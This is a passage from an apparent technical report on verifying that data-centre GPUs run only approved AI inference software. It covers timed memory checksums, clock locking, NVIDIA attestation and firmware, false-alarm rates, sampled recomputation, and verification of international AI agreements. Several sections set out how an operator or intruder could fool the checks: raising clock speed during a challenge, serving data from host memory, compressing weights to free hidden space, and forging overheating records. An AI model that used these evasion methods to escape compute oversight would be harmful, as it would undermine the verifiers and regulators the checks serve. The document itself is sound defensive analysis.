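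The safest time to calibrate is before the operator receives the GPU, but the result may not hold in a rack with different cooling. Supervised calibration on site is probably better. It would have to be repeated after repairs or a move to another server, and each time the verifier would need to know that the device was clean. A full memory wipe beforehand would help with that, but it would not cover the firmware.

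The verifier also cannot measure a GPU's run time at one clock speed and calculate it at another. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) describes a profiling tool that locks a GB200's clock at 1.094 GHz instead of its usual 2.062 GHz. The test kernels took 1.82 to 1.84 times as long at the lower speed, rather than the 1.88 times expected if run time depended only on the clock. This 2–3% error is several times larger than the delay from SAGE's added instruction.

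Memory doesn't speed up with the processor clock, so a wait of 250 cycles at 1.08 GHz becomes about 470 cycles at 2.04 GHz if the memory takes the same time to respond. By SAGE's rule for filling such waits, the checksum would need 32 useful instructions per read instead of 17. A checksum that leaves no idle cycles at one clock speed may leave many at a higher one, and an attacker could use them.

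### Locking the clock

Most drift disappears if the clock stays fixed. *StarSD* (2026), a paper on speeding up text generation, locked a GPU's clock at 2,400 MHz and it stayed there, while the default clock was higher but varied. Jain and colleagues set an upper limit on the MI300X's clock and fixed its memory clock, which made kernel times more consistent. Their limits also shortened the wait for a language model's first word by up to 12%, because the GPU spent less time recovering from power peaks. An operator might therefore willingly accept a clock limit.

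Limiting power instead of locking the clock can make timing noise worse, because differences in chip quality then affect the clock speed rather than the power draw. When Sinha and colleagues reduced the limit on 12 V100s from 300 to 150 watts, the variation between GPUs rose from 9% to 18%. *Benchmark-based Study of CPU/GPU Power-Related Features through JAX and TensorFlow* (2025) also found less consistent run times at some very low power limits and clock speeds.

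A GPU can't hold a locked clock speed if it lacks the power or cooling for it. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* therefore recommends locking the clock at a speed the GPU can sustain under load, not at its peak. This works well for benchmarking, but in attestation it leaves an attacker room to raise the clock. An A100's clock can be set from 210 to 1,410 MHz in steps of 15 MHz. Moving up one step from 1,395 MHz makes the GPU 1.1% faster, enough to hide the 0.7% delay from SAGE's added instruction. Locking at the top speed avoids this, but every GPU could hold that speed only if the checksum had modest power needs.

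Velička and colleagues measured how quickly GPUs change clock speed. They ran a short calculation repeatedly on every multiprocessor, requested a new clock speed, and timed how long it took for the calculation's run time to match that speed. An A100 took between 4 and 23 milliseconds. A GH200, a newer NVIDIA module, usually took less than 100 milliseconds but could take as long as 477. An attacker could therefore leave an A100 at the approved speed, raise the clock when a challenge arrives, and run faster for at least 95% of a half-second check. Reading the clock speed before the check would not reveal this.

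The host normally sets the GPU's clock speed through the driver. Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026), in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, used NVIDIA's management library to change A100 clocks between phases of a training run. Anyone who controls the host can use the same commands to undo a clock lock. They can also misreport the clock speed, since the reading comes from the host, and Monfared and colleagues warn that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. Locking the clock through the driver is therefore useful against accidental variation but gives little protection against an attacker.

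An external lock would prevent the operator's software from changing the setting, for example by placing it under a management controller that accepts commands only from the verifier. Doku and Dinda wanted something similar for their ARM board. On a GPU the firmware controls the clock, so the vendor would have to build the lock or at least make the firmware obey it. If the operator has physical access, someone would also have to seal the controller.

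### Illustration: the smallest detectable change

Suppose the run-to-run noise is 0.9 milliseconds and the verifier sets the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, as SAGE does. The limit then allows an extra

2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 milliseconds.

Now suppose an attacker keeps some data in host memory and must fetch it during the check, over a link that carries 64 GB per second. In 2.25 milliseconds the link can carry

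64 GB/s × 0.00225 s = 144 MB.

The verifier can't reliably detect a transfer smaller than 144 MB in a single pass. A transfer of exactly 144 MB puts the average response time at the limit, so the verifier would miss it half the time. The verifier can catch 99% of attempts only if the transfer takes at least about 4.3 milliseconds, which corresponds to 278 MB.

If the attacker has to repeat the transfer on every pass, the verifier can average *n* passes and reduce the allowance to 2.25/√*n* milliseconds.

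| Passes | Allowance per pass | Data that fits in it | Data caught 99% of the time | Length of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 ms | 144 MB | 278 MB | 0.5 s |
| 25 | 0.45 ms | 29 MB | 56 MB | 12 s |
| 100 | 0.225 ms | 14 MB | 28 MB | 49 s |
| 10,000 | 0.0225 ms | 1.4 MB | 2.8 MB | 82 min |

The last row is unrealistic because it assumes that nothing drifts for 82 minutes. If heat slows the GPU by just 0.1%, each pass takes half a millisecond longer, which is also the time needed to transfer 32 MB. Running more passes can't distinguish the slowdown from such a transfer. The verifier also needs an accurate average to compare with. If it calibrated with only 100 runs, uncertainty in that average raises the allowance in the third row from 14 MB to about 20 MB.

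The example also assumes that the checksum has to wait for the transfer, but an attacker may be able to avoid that wait by fetching data ahead, as in the HBM test. A faster link also helps the attacker, who could move about 1 GB over NVLink within the single-pass allowance.

### Illustration: false alarms across a fleet

Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 accelerators once a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Clean machines then cause

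100,000 × 0.005 = 500 alarms a day.

The verifier could wait for three failures in a row before raising an alarm. If the failures are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.005³, or one in 8 million. The whole fleet would then produce about one false alarm every 80 days.

Suppose instead that 400 of the GPUs are too hot today and fail every check, while the other 99,600 fail 0.1% of the time. The first round still produces about 500 alarms, but 400 remain after three rounds. The fleet studies suggest that real failures would often repeat like this, because slow chips and hot servers tend to stay that way. Calibrating each GPU separately should remove most of the alarms from slow chips. Waiting for a hot GPU to cool before the next attempt would remove others, but would also give an intruder time to clean up.

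Requiring three failures also makes attacks harder to catch. If one check detects an alteration 90% of the time, three independent checks all detect it only 73% of the time. A single check catches the 144 MB transfer half the time, so all three would catch it 12.5% of the time.

The 0.5% rate is uncertain because it is based on the assumption that run times follow a normal distribution. *KernelBrain* (2026), a paper on a system that searches for faster GPU kernels, reports one short kernel whose run times did not. The slowest 10% of its runs took at least 8% longer than the median. A normal distribution with that spread would put the slowest 1% at least 14% above the median, but they were at least 25% above it. Other kernels in the same tests fitted a normal distribution fairly well.

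The verifier should therefore measure the rate of late responses directly, which takes many runs. If none of 100 calibration runs exceeds the limit, the actual false-alarm rate could still be 3%, or 3,000 alarms a day across the fleet. With 2,000 runs, a rate of 0.5% would produce about ten late responses, enough for a rough estimate. At half a second each, those runs take 17 minutes per GPU.

Someone also has to investigate the remaining alarms. GPUs record why they slowed down, and an honest operator could use these records to explain most false alarms quickly. But a dishonest operator could forge a record of overheating whenever altered software made a response late, so the verifier would need its own temperature sensor or have to repeat the check under supervision.

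## An approved inference stack on a data-centre GPU: what the check could confirm

Suppose a server with eight H200s serves one approved language model, and a verifier wants to use a timed check to confirm that the server's whole inference stack is unaltered. The checksum runs as a GPU kernel, so it can cover only the layers that a GPU kernel can read. The verifier must also know what each of those layers should contain.

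### The stack, layer by layer

| Layer | Where it is | Can a GPU kernel read it? | Correct content known in advance? | Changes in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Control processors, reserved part of HBM | No | Only through NVIDIA's reference hashes | Code no, working data yes |
| Driver | Host memory | Not normally | Yes, for a fixed version | Code no, working data yes |
| Libraries | Host memory, with some GPU code in HBM | Only the GPU code | Yes, for fixed versions | Code no, working data yes |
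| Serving program | Host memory | Not normally | Its files, but not its working data | Code no, working data yes |
| GPU kernels | HBM | Yes | Yes, if the operator fixes the build | Rarely |
| Weights | HBM | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attention cache and other working data | HBM and on-chip memory | Mostly | No | With every word |

Apart from some library code, only the GPU kernels and the weights meet both conditions. An intruder could rewrite the serving program to skip a safety filter without changing the GPU's memory. A second checksum, run on the host, could cover some of the software layers there, as Checkmate did on office PCs. But it would have to occupy a hundred or more processor cores, and nobody seems to have built one for such a machine.

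Two clean servers may load different GPU kernels. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) mentions an autotuner in FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels. The autotuner times several candidate kernels on the machine and picks the fastest for each input shape. The operator would have to save one set of choices and use it on every server, or the verifier would have to accept any approved candidate.

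The weights are the largest layer and the easiest to check, but the copy in memory may not match the published file. The serving program splits the weights among the GPUs and may reorder them or convert them to a lower precision. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) warns that a hash taken too early in loading can miss such changes. The verifier therefore needs each GPU's share of the weights in its final form.

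The attention cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. It can fill tens of gigabytes. A verifier would have to rerun every open conversation to work out the cache's correct contents, and that would require the users' text. The check must therefore either skip the cache, which leaves room to hide something, or clear it first.

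Reading HBM also depends on the driver. A GPU kernel uses virtual addresses, and the driver sets up the tables that translate them into physical locations. Some of those locations can be in host memory, and NVIDIA's software uses this feature for ordinary programs. An altered driver could use it to keep part of the approved weights in host memory. The unmodified checksum would then fetch them over the bus without executing any extra instructions. SAGE's measurement of an added instruction therefore doesn't cover this attack, which the check can detect only because transfers over the bus are slower.

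### Firmware that only NVIDIA can change

An NVIDIA GPU contains several small control processors in addition to its multiprocessors. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how they start on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and on the newer Blackwell generation:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power.
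2. The driver tells the FSP where to find a small loader program and supplies the loader's signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts the loader.
4. The loader checks and starts the main firmware, which runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP) and manages the GPU's resources.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes another processor, SEC2, which decrypts and verifies data in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. Outsiders can't tell exactly how the processors divide the work. An NVIDIA engineer's forum post puts SEC2 at the end of the start-up chain, but according to the kernel documentation it plays no part in this boot process. NVIDIA's patents and a company talk also disagree about whether SEC2 or the FSP produces the GPU's attestation report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes that this doesn't affect security because NVIDIA's design trusts both processors. That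 is reasonable for a cloud customer, but it won't reassure a verifier who doesn't trust NVIDIA.

The main firmware also reserves part of HBM. *Hopper/Blackwell: larger WPR2 (GSP) heap* (2026), a Linux driver patch by NVIDIA engineer John Hubbard, gives the size as 22 + 14 + 96 MiB, plus 96 KiB for each gigabyte of GPU memory. On an H200 this is about 145 MiB, or 0.1% of its memory. An earlier draft of the patch put the figure for Hopper at about 188 MB.

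This memory is in a write-protected region. According to *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* in the Linux kernel documentation, which covers the A100's generation and earlier ones, only firmware at the highest privilege level can set up the region, not the host processor, and the hardware must first check the firmware's signature. Only code at that level can access the region afterwards, according to *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* in the same documentation.

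Doku and Dinda put their checksum inside the firmware of an ARM board. On an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA would have to sign firmware containing such a checksum. A checksum in an ordinary GPU kernel can't read the firmware. The verifier can inspect the firmware file that comes with the driver, but this doesn't prove that the GPU System Processor (GSP) is running it. 145 MiB is far too small for a large model but more than enough for malicious code.

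Signing restricts who can change the firmware. An intruder would need NVIDIA's signing key, a flaw in the signature check, or an old version that NVIDIA signed before it discovered a bug and that the GPU still accepts. Because an intruder could load an old version, the verifier has to know which version is running. Signing doesn't restrict NVIDIA, or a government that can compel it, because NVIDIA can sign any firmware.

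### What NVIDIA's attestation measures

NVIDIA's own attestation can cover the layers that a GPU kernel can't read. Each attestation report contains 64 records of measurements, which are hashes of parts of the GPU's state. The GPU derives the key that signs the report at start-up, by combining its built-in secret key with measurements of the firmware.

NVIDIA provides open-source software that can compare the measurements with its reference files locally, including on GPUs that are not in confidential mode.

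The GPU measures only a set of important registers and settings that NVIDIA chose. Hashing all the GPU's registers and memory would be impractical, and NVIDIA would have no fixed values to compare most of them with. The published reference values don't include the weights or the users' GPU kernels.

For the software on the host, the operator can use a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the rest of the host can't read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combined check in which the verifier receives the GPU's report and a signed statement from the processor about the software loaded at launch. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after both pass.

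This protection slows inference somewhat. In NVIDIA's tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. The company's headline figure of 98% of normal speed is near the favourable end of that range.

Gloria Z describes several gaps between such a report and what a regulator would want to know:

- **Incomplete measurements.** A setting or environment variable can change how a server behaves. If the launch measurement leaves it out, an operator can change it without affecting the report.
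- **Changes after launch.** An attacker who exploits a bug in the running system can replace programs or settings. A new report every hour would mostly repeat the measurements from launch.
- **Other virtual machines.** The operator can start a second one that nobody has asked to attest. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, using 1% of the capacity this way would provide 10^24 operations in about four months. That is the threshold in one proposed treaty.

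The report also depends on components that outsiders can't examine. Census Labs, a security consultancy, tested confidential machines with H100s in Google's cloud. The main attestation steps worked as expected, but the consultancy could not independently verify the firmware they rely on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that some of the data that coordinates the driver and the GSP travels unencrypted, which might let an attacker on the host repeat, reorder or drop commands. Gloria Z expects that a state with the hardware in its possession could extract keys from it fairly easily.

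A timed check is useful only if the verifier trusts NVIDIA's firmware but doubts another part of the attestation, for example because someone may have stolen a signing key or altered the software since launch. A verifier that trusts both the firmware and the keys doesn't need a clock, because attested software can hash the weights and return a signed result. If the verifier distrusts the firmware, a timed checksum doesn't help, because the firmware controls the processor that runs it.

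### Why the older designs don't transfer directly

Even with trusted firmware, a check of all the HBM would differ from the checks researchers have built. SAGE reads a region that fits in the A100's cache. Monfared and colleagues test 60 GB but use random data, not an approved program.

TrustCheckpoints works because any word that malicious code displaces has to come from slower memory. On a GPU, HBM is slower than the caches, shared memory and registers above it. An A100 has 448 KB of registers, cache and shared memory in each of its 108 multiprocessors, plus a 40 MB shared cache:

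108 × 448 KB + 40 MB ≈ 88 MB.

An attacker could keep a few megabytes of approved data in on-chip memory and return it faster than HBM could. Altered code can also keep running from the instruction cache after the approved code is restored in memory. The checksum therefore has to fill the on-chip memory with its own data, as SAGE does with the registers.

The polynomial that Doku and Dinda use is even less suitable. Each step of Horner's rule needs the previous step's result, so a single polynomial uses only one of an H200's nearly 17,000 arithmetic units. Reading 141 GB in 8-byte words takes 17.6 billion steps, or about three minutes at 20 cycles per step and 2 GHz. An attacker could split the polynomial into thousands of parts, compute them in parallel, and finish in well under a second. The verifier would have to split it in the same way, but Gligor and Woo's proof doesn't cover GPUs,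 so finding the fastest version would again depend on careful engineering.

**Data in slower memory.** The memory hierarchy does help the verifier against anything too large for the chip. An H200 can read its HBM at 4,800 GB per second but can read host memory at only about 64. If the attacker overlaps the two perfectly, the share of the data that can come from host memory without delaying the answer is

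64 / 4,800 ≈ 1.3%,

or about 2 GB. This is enough for a small language model and doesn't depend on how long the check lasts. A neighbouring GPU could supply about 14 GB over NVLink, unless the verifier fills every GPU's memory at the same time.

NVIDIA's confidential mode would lower the limit on how much data an attacker could supply from host memory. It prevents GPU kernels from reading host memory directly, so data has to pass through encrypted transfers. These ran at about 4 GB per second when NVIDIA introduced the mode on the H100. At that speed, the limit would be about 0.08% of the data, or roughly 125 MB. Newer systems may encrypt faster, and the verifier would have to trust NVIDIA's confirmation that the mode is on.

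The H200 is sold as a 141 GB card, but the blog post *Why does an NVIDIA H100 80GB card offer 85.52 GB?* reports that the H200's software lists 143,771 MiB, or 150.75 GB. NVIDIA's figure is close to the capacity in gibibytes, which are 7% larger than gigabytes. A verifier who fills only 141 billion bytes would leave almost 10 GB free, enough for a model of nearly 20 billion parameters at four bits each.

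### Weights that take up less space than they should

Unlike random data, model weights can be compressed, so an operator could store the approved weights in a smaller form and use the freed space for something else.

Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16, with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the rough size of the number) and 7 for the remaining digits. Most weights in a model are of similar size, so a few exponents occur very often. *ZipServ* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured three widely used models and found that the exponent carries only 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) found slightly higher values, 2.69 to 3.35 bits. The sign and the remaining digits hardly compress, so the theoretical minimum is around 10.6 to 11.3 bits per weight instead of 16.

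Working systems come close to this. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes a method that compresses BF16 models to about 70% of their original size and decompresses them on the GPU. Bravo and colleagues cut GPU memory use by up to 27.5% while reproducing the model's outputs exactly.

Fan and colleagues save up to 30% with a simple code. In almost every weight matrix they examined, the seven most common exponents are consecutive numbers, and on average these cover 97.1% of the weights. Three bits can identify one of the seven or mark the weight as an exception. A common weight then needs 3 + 8 = 11 bits, and an exception needs 3 + 16 = 19. The average is

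0.971 × 11 + 0.029 × 19 ≈ 11.2 bits,

which is 70% of the original size.

The savings from compressing 8-bit weights are less certain. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports that these weights shrink to between 55% and 70% of their original size. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) derives an exponent entropy of 1.6 to 2.67 bits for weights that follow a bell curve. Adding the sign bit and three mantissa bits gives 5.6 to 6.67 bits, or 70% to 83% of the original eight. The measured savings are larger than these theoretical ones, so a cautious verifier would plan for the measured savings.

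Suppose each H200 holds 110 GB of BF16 weights. Compressing them to 70% of their size frees 33 GB, enough for a second model with 66 billion four-bit parameters. That is far more memory than the 2 GB that the attacker can hide by using host memory.

Decompressing the weights may not slow the checksum enough to expose the attack. Fan and colleagues developed a format that decompresses weights on their way into the arithmetic units. It served models 1.22 times faster on average than vLLM, a popular serving program, because reading less data from memory saved more time than decompression took. Older methods do slow a GPU down. On an L40S, Fan and colleagues found that decompression alone took 1.56 to 3.44 times as long with these methods as the calculation that used the weights.

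A checksum limited mainly by memory speed could have the same problem. Reading 110 GB in order takes an H200 about 23 milliseconds, while reading the compressed version takes about 16. The attacker would then have 7 milliseconds to decompress it before the answer was late. Fan and colleagues used GPUs with slower memory, so the attacker's advantage would probably be smaller on an H200, but nobody has tested this.

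The verifier has at least three possible defences:

- **More arithmetic.** If the checksum keeps the arithmetic units as busy as the memory, decompression has to compete with it for time.
- **Scattered reads.** A GPU fetches at least 32 bytes at a time. In Fan and colleagues' format, the exponent codes are stored separately from the other bits, so one scattered read of the original weights becomes at least two reads of the compressed ones. An attacker could design a better layout, but compressed groups would still often straddle two fetches.
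- **Encrypted weights.** Perito and Tsudik's encryption trick would also work here, because encrypted weights don't compress.

### How much serving time the checks would take

At full speed, an H200 reads 141 GB of memory in 29 milliseconds and its full 150.75 GB in 31 milliseconds. Covering all of the memory with reads at random addresses takes longer. By the *N* ln *N* rule, with memory divided into 32-byte pieces, the GPU has to read about 3.4 TB, which takes at least 0.7 seconds.

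Preparing the memory takes longer. Moving a 40 GB attention cache to host memory and back takes about 1.25 seconds. Eight GPUs hold about 1.2 TB, and sending enough encrypted data to replace all of it takes 24 seconds over a 400-gigabit link.

| Check | Time out of service | Lost if hourly | Lost if every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read HBM once, without verifying the cache | 0.03 s | 0.001% | 0.05% |
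| Move the cache out, then read all HBM in random order | 2 s | 0.06% | 3.3% |
| Replace all HBM with encrypted data | 24 s | 0.7% | 40% |

These are lower bounds because they leave out the time to finish current requests and, in the last row, to rebuild the attention cache. The second option also lets an attacker move a hidden program out along with the cache and bring it back afterwards. Discarding the cache prevents this, but the server then has to process every open conversation again.

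Many operators could accept even a 24-second check every hour. The verifier's workload may matter more, because it has to hold the approved weights and repeat each checksum, which took SAGE's verifier much longer than it took the GPU. Frequent checks also leave a time-of-check gap. With a 2-second check every hour, an intruder has almost the whole hour to use altered software, unless installing and removing the alteration takes longer than that.

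### Who would want such a check

The timed check suits a company that fears an intruder on its own servers, because the company knows its hardware, holds the weights, can calibrate each GPU and has no reason to cheat. But restarting a suspicious server from a clean copy of the software is easier, so the timed check is attractive mainly if it can detect an unsuspected intrusion without a restart.

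A cloud customer has less control over the hardware and will usually find NVIDIA's attestation more practical. A regulator would need someone on site to inspect the server, because the operator can add hardware. Once inspectors are there, they can also install the software themselves or attach their own monitoring devices.

Agreements between rival states are the hardest case. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to verify them. One relies on security features in the chips, two rely on separate devices that monitor network traffic or measurements such as power use, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think security features in chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems.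 They expect that states could circumvent all the technical methods until substantial further research is done.

Cankaya's 2026 design avoids the problem of untrusted chips as far as possible. Each side relies only on chips made in its own country, even if inspectors have examined the others. One reason is that researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The design works as follows:

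1. Simple devices called network taps copy all traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They send the verifier only hashes of it.
2. The operator stores the traffic itself, or keeps the means to reproduce it.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching traffic to a small, isolated group of computers in the same data centre.
4. Computers that the operator, the verifier and a third party trust each repeat the calculation. They release a result only if they agree.

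Guards and sensors protect the equipment and look for hidden connections, and memory wipes remove undeclared data. The operator's secrets stay in the building. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design is still a working draft, and nobody has built the complete system.

Timed memory checks are optional in this design, and Cankaya would use them mainly to find out where data is stored. A server can read its own memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, whereas fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. A carefully tuned connection might reveal the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this on AI servers. An ordinary driver, which can take over 100 microseconds to wake up, would hide the difference.

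In December 2025, researchers sketched a more ambitious way for a GPU's owner to prove, without special hardware, that the GPU is doing almost nothing except an approved calculation. Their simplest protocol proves that the GPU is idle. As in the seed-based memory wipes, the GPU fills its memory with data that takes too long to recompute on demand. The verifier then keeps sending fresh random values. The GPU expands each value into a long string of bits, combines it with the stored data, and returns a single bit that depends on both. Guessing the bit works half the time, but guessing 20 in a row works only about once in a million attempts.

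The researchers had not tried this on a GPU. They pointed out that the owner might fetch missing data from a disk, or let the host's processor compute the answers. Matrix multiplication might prevent the owner from using the host's processor, because a GPU multiplies matrices much faster.

Proving that a GPU runs only approved inference is much harder. In the sketch, the verifier scrambles the contents of memory and supplies a program that unscrambles a small block, performs one step of the approved calculation and scrambles the result. The owner must not be able to extract the unscrambling method from the program's code, and known ways of disguising code that thoroughly are far too slow to run a language model.

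The researchers doubted that the problem was well motivated. Two states that want GPUs to serve only one known model can put them in a third country and have technicians from both sides set up each machine together. If they want the GPUs to be idle, they can check power use and cooling. This objection is strong wherever inspectors can visit, and timed checks would need inspectors anyway to rule out helper devices. The researchers still thought the methods might be useful for a related problem, and suggested that finding one should come first.

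### Memory checks compared with recomputed answers

Cankaya's main evidence is recomputation, which looks at what a server produced instead of what its memory contains. If a fraction *p* of the recorded calculations are false, and the verifier repeats *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 300 samples, the verifier has a 95% chance of detecting a server that gives false records 1% of the time. Detecting a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes 3,000 samples. The number of samples needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, so a larger data centre needs fewer samples per server.

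Recomputation must reproduce the original rounding. Cankaya therefore asks the operator to record the GPU model, the exact weights, how the operator divided the work among GPUs, the software versions, and how many requests the GPU processed together. Only the number of requests changes while the server runs, so the extra record is small.

The two methods detect different kinds of cheating:

| What the operator or intruder does | Sampled recomputation | Timed memory check |
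|---|---|---|
| Serves a cheaper model between checks, then restores the approved one | Likely to detect it | Misses it |
| Adds a hidden branch to a GPU kernel that affects one request in a million | Catches it 0.3% of the time with 3,000 samples | Can detect the altered code |
| Keeps an unused 30 GB model in HBM | Misses it | Can detect it, if compression doesn't hide it |
| Alters the firmware without changing any answers | Misses it | Misses it |

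The memory check covers code that has not run yet, and recomputation covers the hours between memory checks. Recomputation also doesn't depend on the GPU's firmware, because it checks the output by repeating the work on other machines. The operator can use any hardware and software that gives the declared results.

Recomputation requires the operator to keep users' conversations and send some of them to the isolated computers, while a memory check needs only the approved software and weights. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, could eventually remove the need for those computers. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed, proving 3,000 samples would take one A100 about 28 days.

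Recomputation also cannot detect work that the operator never declares. A server could answer every request correctly while using its spare capacity to train a second model. Cankaya's taps would capture the second model only when it left the monitored group of servers. The design therefore also compares the declared work with what the hardware could have done in the same time, and uses wipes to delete whatever data has accumulated on those servers.
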